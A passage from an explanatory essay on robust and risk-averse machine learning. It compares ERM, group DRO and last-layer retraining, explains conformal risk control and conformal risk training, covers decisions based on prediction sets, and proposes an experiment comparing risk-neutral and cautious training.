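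These results concern prediction, where one model can fit every training example, so they don't apply directly to the delivery robot. No policy can keep route A's reward without its accidents, so the route with the best expected return still differs from the route with the best CVaR, however large the robot's network is.

### Retraining only the last layer

If ERM and group DRO can end up with similar models, a model that fails on rare groups may still contain the information needed to classify them correctly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. An ERM classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4% on ordinary test images. The same classifier scored 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey,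 so it could recognise the birds but had put too much weight on the background.

This network had already been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which may have taught it much of what it needed to recognise birds. Kirichenko and colleagues found similar results on other data without such pretraining.

Their remedy changes only the last layer, which combines the features computed by the rest of the network into a prediction.

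1. The developer trains the whole network by ERM on the original data.
2. The developer collects a smaller dataset in which every group is equally common, so that the misleading cue no longer predicts the label.
3. The developer freezes the features, discards the last layer and trains a new one on the balanced data, with a penalty that encourages it to ignore unhelpful features.

The table compares this method with ERM and group DRO. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy, in per cent. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which a mention of a religion, for example, can mislead a toxicity classifier.

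| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, then a new last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 77.7 / 81.4 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 69.9 / 88.9 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

The new last layer came within 3 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on every dataset and slightly exceeded it on two. This is good evidence that ERM can preserve the features needed to add caution later, with a new last layer choosing which of them to use.

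Someone still has to identify the cue that will fail and label examples in which it does. In these tests, retraining the last layer required group labels only for the validation set, which supplied the balanced data, while group DRO also required them for the whole training set. A developer who learns about the cue after training can therefore retrain the last layer, but can use group DRO only if there is time to label the training data and start again. If nobody identifies the cue, neither method can be used in this form. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later method by Qiu and colleagues that reduces the need for group labels by giving more weight to held-out examples with high losses.

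ERM does not always preserve the right features. In another test, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The vehicle determined the correct label, and the digit was the misleading cue. A new last layer could not reliably recover the vehicle when the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, but it could when the digit was wrong in just 1% of training images. Even without extra weight, a few exceptions in training may therefore be enough for ERM to preserve features that the system will need later.

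Retraining one layer may also be too small a change. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture, and when texture and shape conflicted, a standard network classified by shape in 21.4% of cases. Training a new last layer on images without reliable texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the entire network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1% with the new last layer and to 60.3% when the entire network was trained.

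The comparisons between ERM, group DRO and last-layer retraining date from 2019 to 2022 and used networks that are small by current standards. More recently, researchers have studied how much a developer loses by changing only the threshold at which a finished model acts.

### Calibrating a finished predictor

Suppose a model gives each pixel of a medical image a probability of belonging to a tumour. A doctor may want to miss at most 5% of tumour pixels on average. Lowering the threshold for marking a pixel reduces misses but produces more false alarms.

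Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses the threshold from N calibration images that the model did not train on. Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, state the rule as follows. Let Lᵢ(λ) be the share of tumour pixels missed in image i at threshold λ, and let B be the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. The operator uses the highest threshold that satisfies

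(B + L₁(λ) + … + L_N(λ)) / (N + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit on the average loss. With 99 calibration images and α = 0.05, the losses on those images may add up to at most 4, an average of about 4%. With α = 0.01, the model may not miss a single tumour pixel in any of the 99.

The guarantee that the expected loss on the next image is at most α has a short proof.

1. Imagine that the operator also knew the loss on the next image and chose the highest threshold at which all N + 1 losses averaged at most α.
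2. If the images are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next image is equally likely to be any of the N + 1. Its expected loss at the imagined threshold is therefore at most α.
3. The actual rule assumes the largest possible loss for the next image, so it never chooses a higher threshold. Because the loss never falls as the threshold rises, the expected loss at the actual threshold is also at most α.

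The proof holds for any model, including one trained only for average accuracy. It assumes that the deployment images are exchangeable with the calibration images, which may not be true of images from a new type of scanner. The limit applies to the average over images, so the model may still miss most of a tumour in one patient.

Yeh and colleagues extend the method to tail risks. To limit the average loss in the worst fraction a of cases, they replace each loss L by

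t + max(L − t, 0)/a,

where t is a number chosen without looking at the calibration data. The average of this quantity is never lower than the CVaR of the loss, whatever t is. Keeping the average below the limit therefore keeps the CVaR below it too.

### Putting the limit into training

Changing the threshold can trade misses for false alarms, but it can't make the model better at telling tumours from healthy tissue. Yeh and colleagues therefore include the calibration in training. They start from a pretrained model, and each training step works as follows.

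1. The procedure splits a batch of training examples at random into two halves.
2. It uses the first half to compute the threshold that conformal risk control would choose.
3. It applies that threshold to the second half and measures the cost that the developer wants to reduce, such as the number of false alarms.
4. It adjusts the model to lower that cost, taking into account that a change in the model also changes the threshold.

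In the tumour task, the threshold equals the model's score for one particular pixel in the first half, so the procedure can compute the effect in step 4 exactly. Building caution into training improves performance at the required level of safety, but the developer still has to calibrate the model on fresh data afterwards, and the guarantee comes from this last calibration.

The first experiment used colonoscopy images of polyps. All the models in the table went through the same final calibration, and their average miss rates were close to the limits. The table gives false-alarm rates in per cent.

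| Training before calibration | Misses limited to 1% | Misses limited to 5% | Misses limited to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model only | 84.1 | 52.4 | 25.6 |
| Further training on ordinary loss | 81.1 | 58.0 | 29.3 |
| Conformal risk training | 46.5 | 38.5 | 15.2 |

Conformal risk training cut false alarms by 27% to 45% relative to the pretrained model. More training on the ordinary loss did not help consistently, so extra training alone does not explain the gain.

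In the second experiment, a battery operator used predicted electricity prices to decide when to charge and discharge. Yeh and colleagues limited the average financial loss over the worst 10%, 5% or 1% of days. Conformal risk training improved the operator's objective, which combines profit with battery wear and spare capacity, by 7.2% to 22.6% over calibration alone. Training directly on that objective before calibration brought no improvement. The tail guarantee is less secure here because its formula requires the largest possible loss, which Yeh and colleagues took from the losses seen in training and validation data. A price spike that caused a larger loss could break the guarantee.

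These gains show the value of training for a known limit. Yeh and colleagues trained a separate model for each limit in the polyp task and tested each one only at its own limit, so the results don't show what happens if the limit changes later. Such a change could hurt performance, because conformal risk training raised the ordinary loss, which measures how poorly the predicted probabilities fit the labels, from 2.8 to between 5.8 and 11.9. Both approaches began with a pretrained model. The experiments therefore support fine-tuning once the limit is known, and give little reason to avoid average-loss training before then.

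### Forecasts and prediction sets

How much caution a user can add also depends on the form of the model's output. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted, so that events given a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. A user who maximises expected utility does best by acting as if a calibrated forecast were correct. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) looked for the corresponding result for risk-averse users.

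Kiyani and colleagues consider a user who wants a utility guarantee that fails with probability at most α and is as high as possible on average. In finance, such a guarantee is called value at risk. They prove that the user loses nothing by relying on prediction sets, which are lists of possible outcomes that contain the true one with probability at least 1 − α. The user takes the action with the highest worst-case utility over the outcomes in the set.

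1. Take any choice of actions and guarantees that fails with probability at most α. For each case, list the outcomes in which the action meets its guarantee. These lists contain the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α, so they are valid prediction sets.
2. Within each list, the original action always meets its guarantee. The action with the best worst result must do at least as well.
3. Conversely, the worst result within any valid prediction set is a guarantee that fails only when the true outcome is outside the set, which happens with probability at most α.

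Such a guarantee does not account for how bad the outcome is when it fails. Suppose the robot is allowed a 15% chance that the guarantee fails. Route A has an accident only 10% of the time, so a valid prediction set can leave the accident out. The robot then takes A, with a guarantee of 10, although an accident would return −20. If the allowed chance is only 5%, the set has to include the accident, and the robot takes B.

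Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, correct for this when the user cares about expected loss. In terms of returns, their rule scores each action by

worst return inside the set − α · max(worst return inside − worst return outside, 0).

The formula follows from assuming that an adversary assigns probability α to the worst outcome outside the set and the remaining probability to the worst outcome inside it. At α = 0.15, route A scores 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 5.5, so the robot takes B for a return of 6. The proof assumes that the set covers the truth often enough for every type of input, which is generally impossible to ensure with continuous data. Wang and Dobriban therefore use sets with correct coverage on average. They report fewer critical mistakes in medical diagnosis and other safety-critical tasks, especially when errors outside the set are severe.

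Both methods can build their sets from the probabilities of any trained classifier, so a model trained for average loss can serve both risk-neutral and risk-averse users. But the developer has to keep the probabilities, because a more cautious user can't build a set from the model's preferred action alone. Whoever constructs the set also has to know the user's utilities, because a set designed for one decision may be a poor guide to another.

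### The missing experiment

The best evidence for adding caution later is that an ERM network with a new last layer came close to group DRO on four benchmarks. Conformal risk training is the clearest evidence for building it in, because it produced far fewer false alarms at the same miss rate. Constrained PPO also did better than TRAM in most settings tested. In all three comparisons, however, the method with built-in caution trained on the same risk that the experimenters later measured, which a developer who doesn't know the risk can't do.

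Kirichenko and colleagues mention a study by Izmailov and colleagues that comes closer to a fair comparison. In that study, features from ERM were highly competitive with those from specialised methods such as group DRO, but group DRO still trained on the groups that mattered in the test.

A decisive experiment would use the same tasks and budget for both kinds of training, and draw the risks only afterwards.

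1. The experimenters choose a list of source tasks, a network size and a number of training steps. They train one library for expected reward and others with a variance penalty or CVaR at several fixed levels. A further library trains for expected reward on tasks with varied hazards, to test whether variety matters more than the objective.
2. They freeze all the libraries. A separate team then draws hazards from a distribution that it wrote down in advance, including small forbidden zones, widespread costs and changes in random events.
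3. They apply the same rules for choosing policies to every library. One rule should find the least risky mixture that meets a reward floor, so that a poor selection rule does not hide a good library.
4. They report reward and harm together, and compare each result with a policy trained on the revealed hazard. They also repeat the test without revealing the hazard.
5. They use many hazards and several training runs for each library. A thousand episodes with one barrier give a precise result for that barrier but reveal little about the next.

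The experiment would also test the minimax theorem's premise that the hull of the risk-neutral library contains the hulls of the cautious ones. If the risk-neutral library had lower regret for most revealed hazards, that would support training for expected reward when a hazard map will arrive in time. If the libraries differed little, the developer should spend the effort on better selection rules. A cautious library might have lower regret only when the hazard stays hidden. The choice of objective would then depend mainly on whether anyone can identify the hazard before the system acts.

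A version with classifiers would take fewer resources. The experimenters could train one network by ERM and another by group DRO to ignore backgrounds, then announce that a different cue, such as the image's colour tint, will fail at deployment. They would retrain both last layers on the same balanced data. If the group DRO network did better, training for caution about one cue would have helped with another that was not specified in advance.
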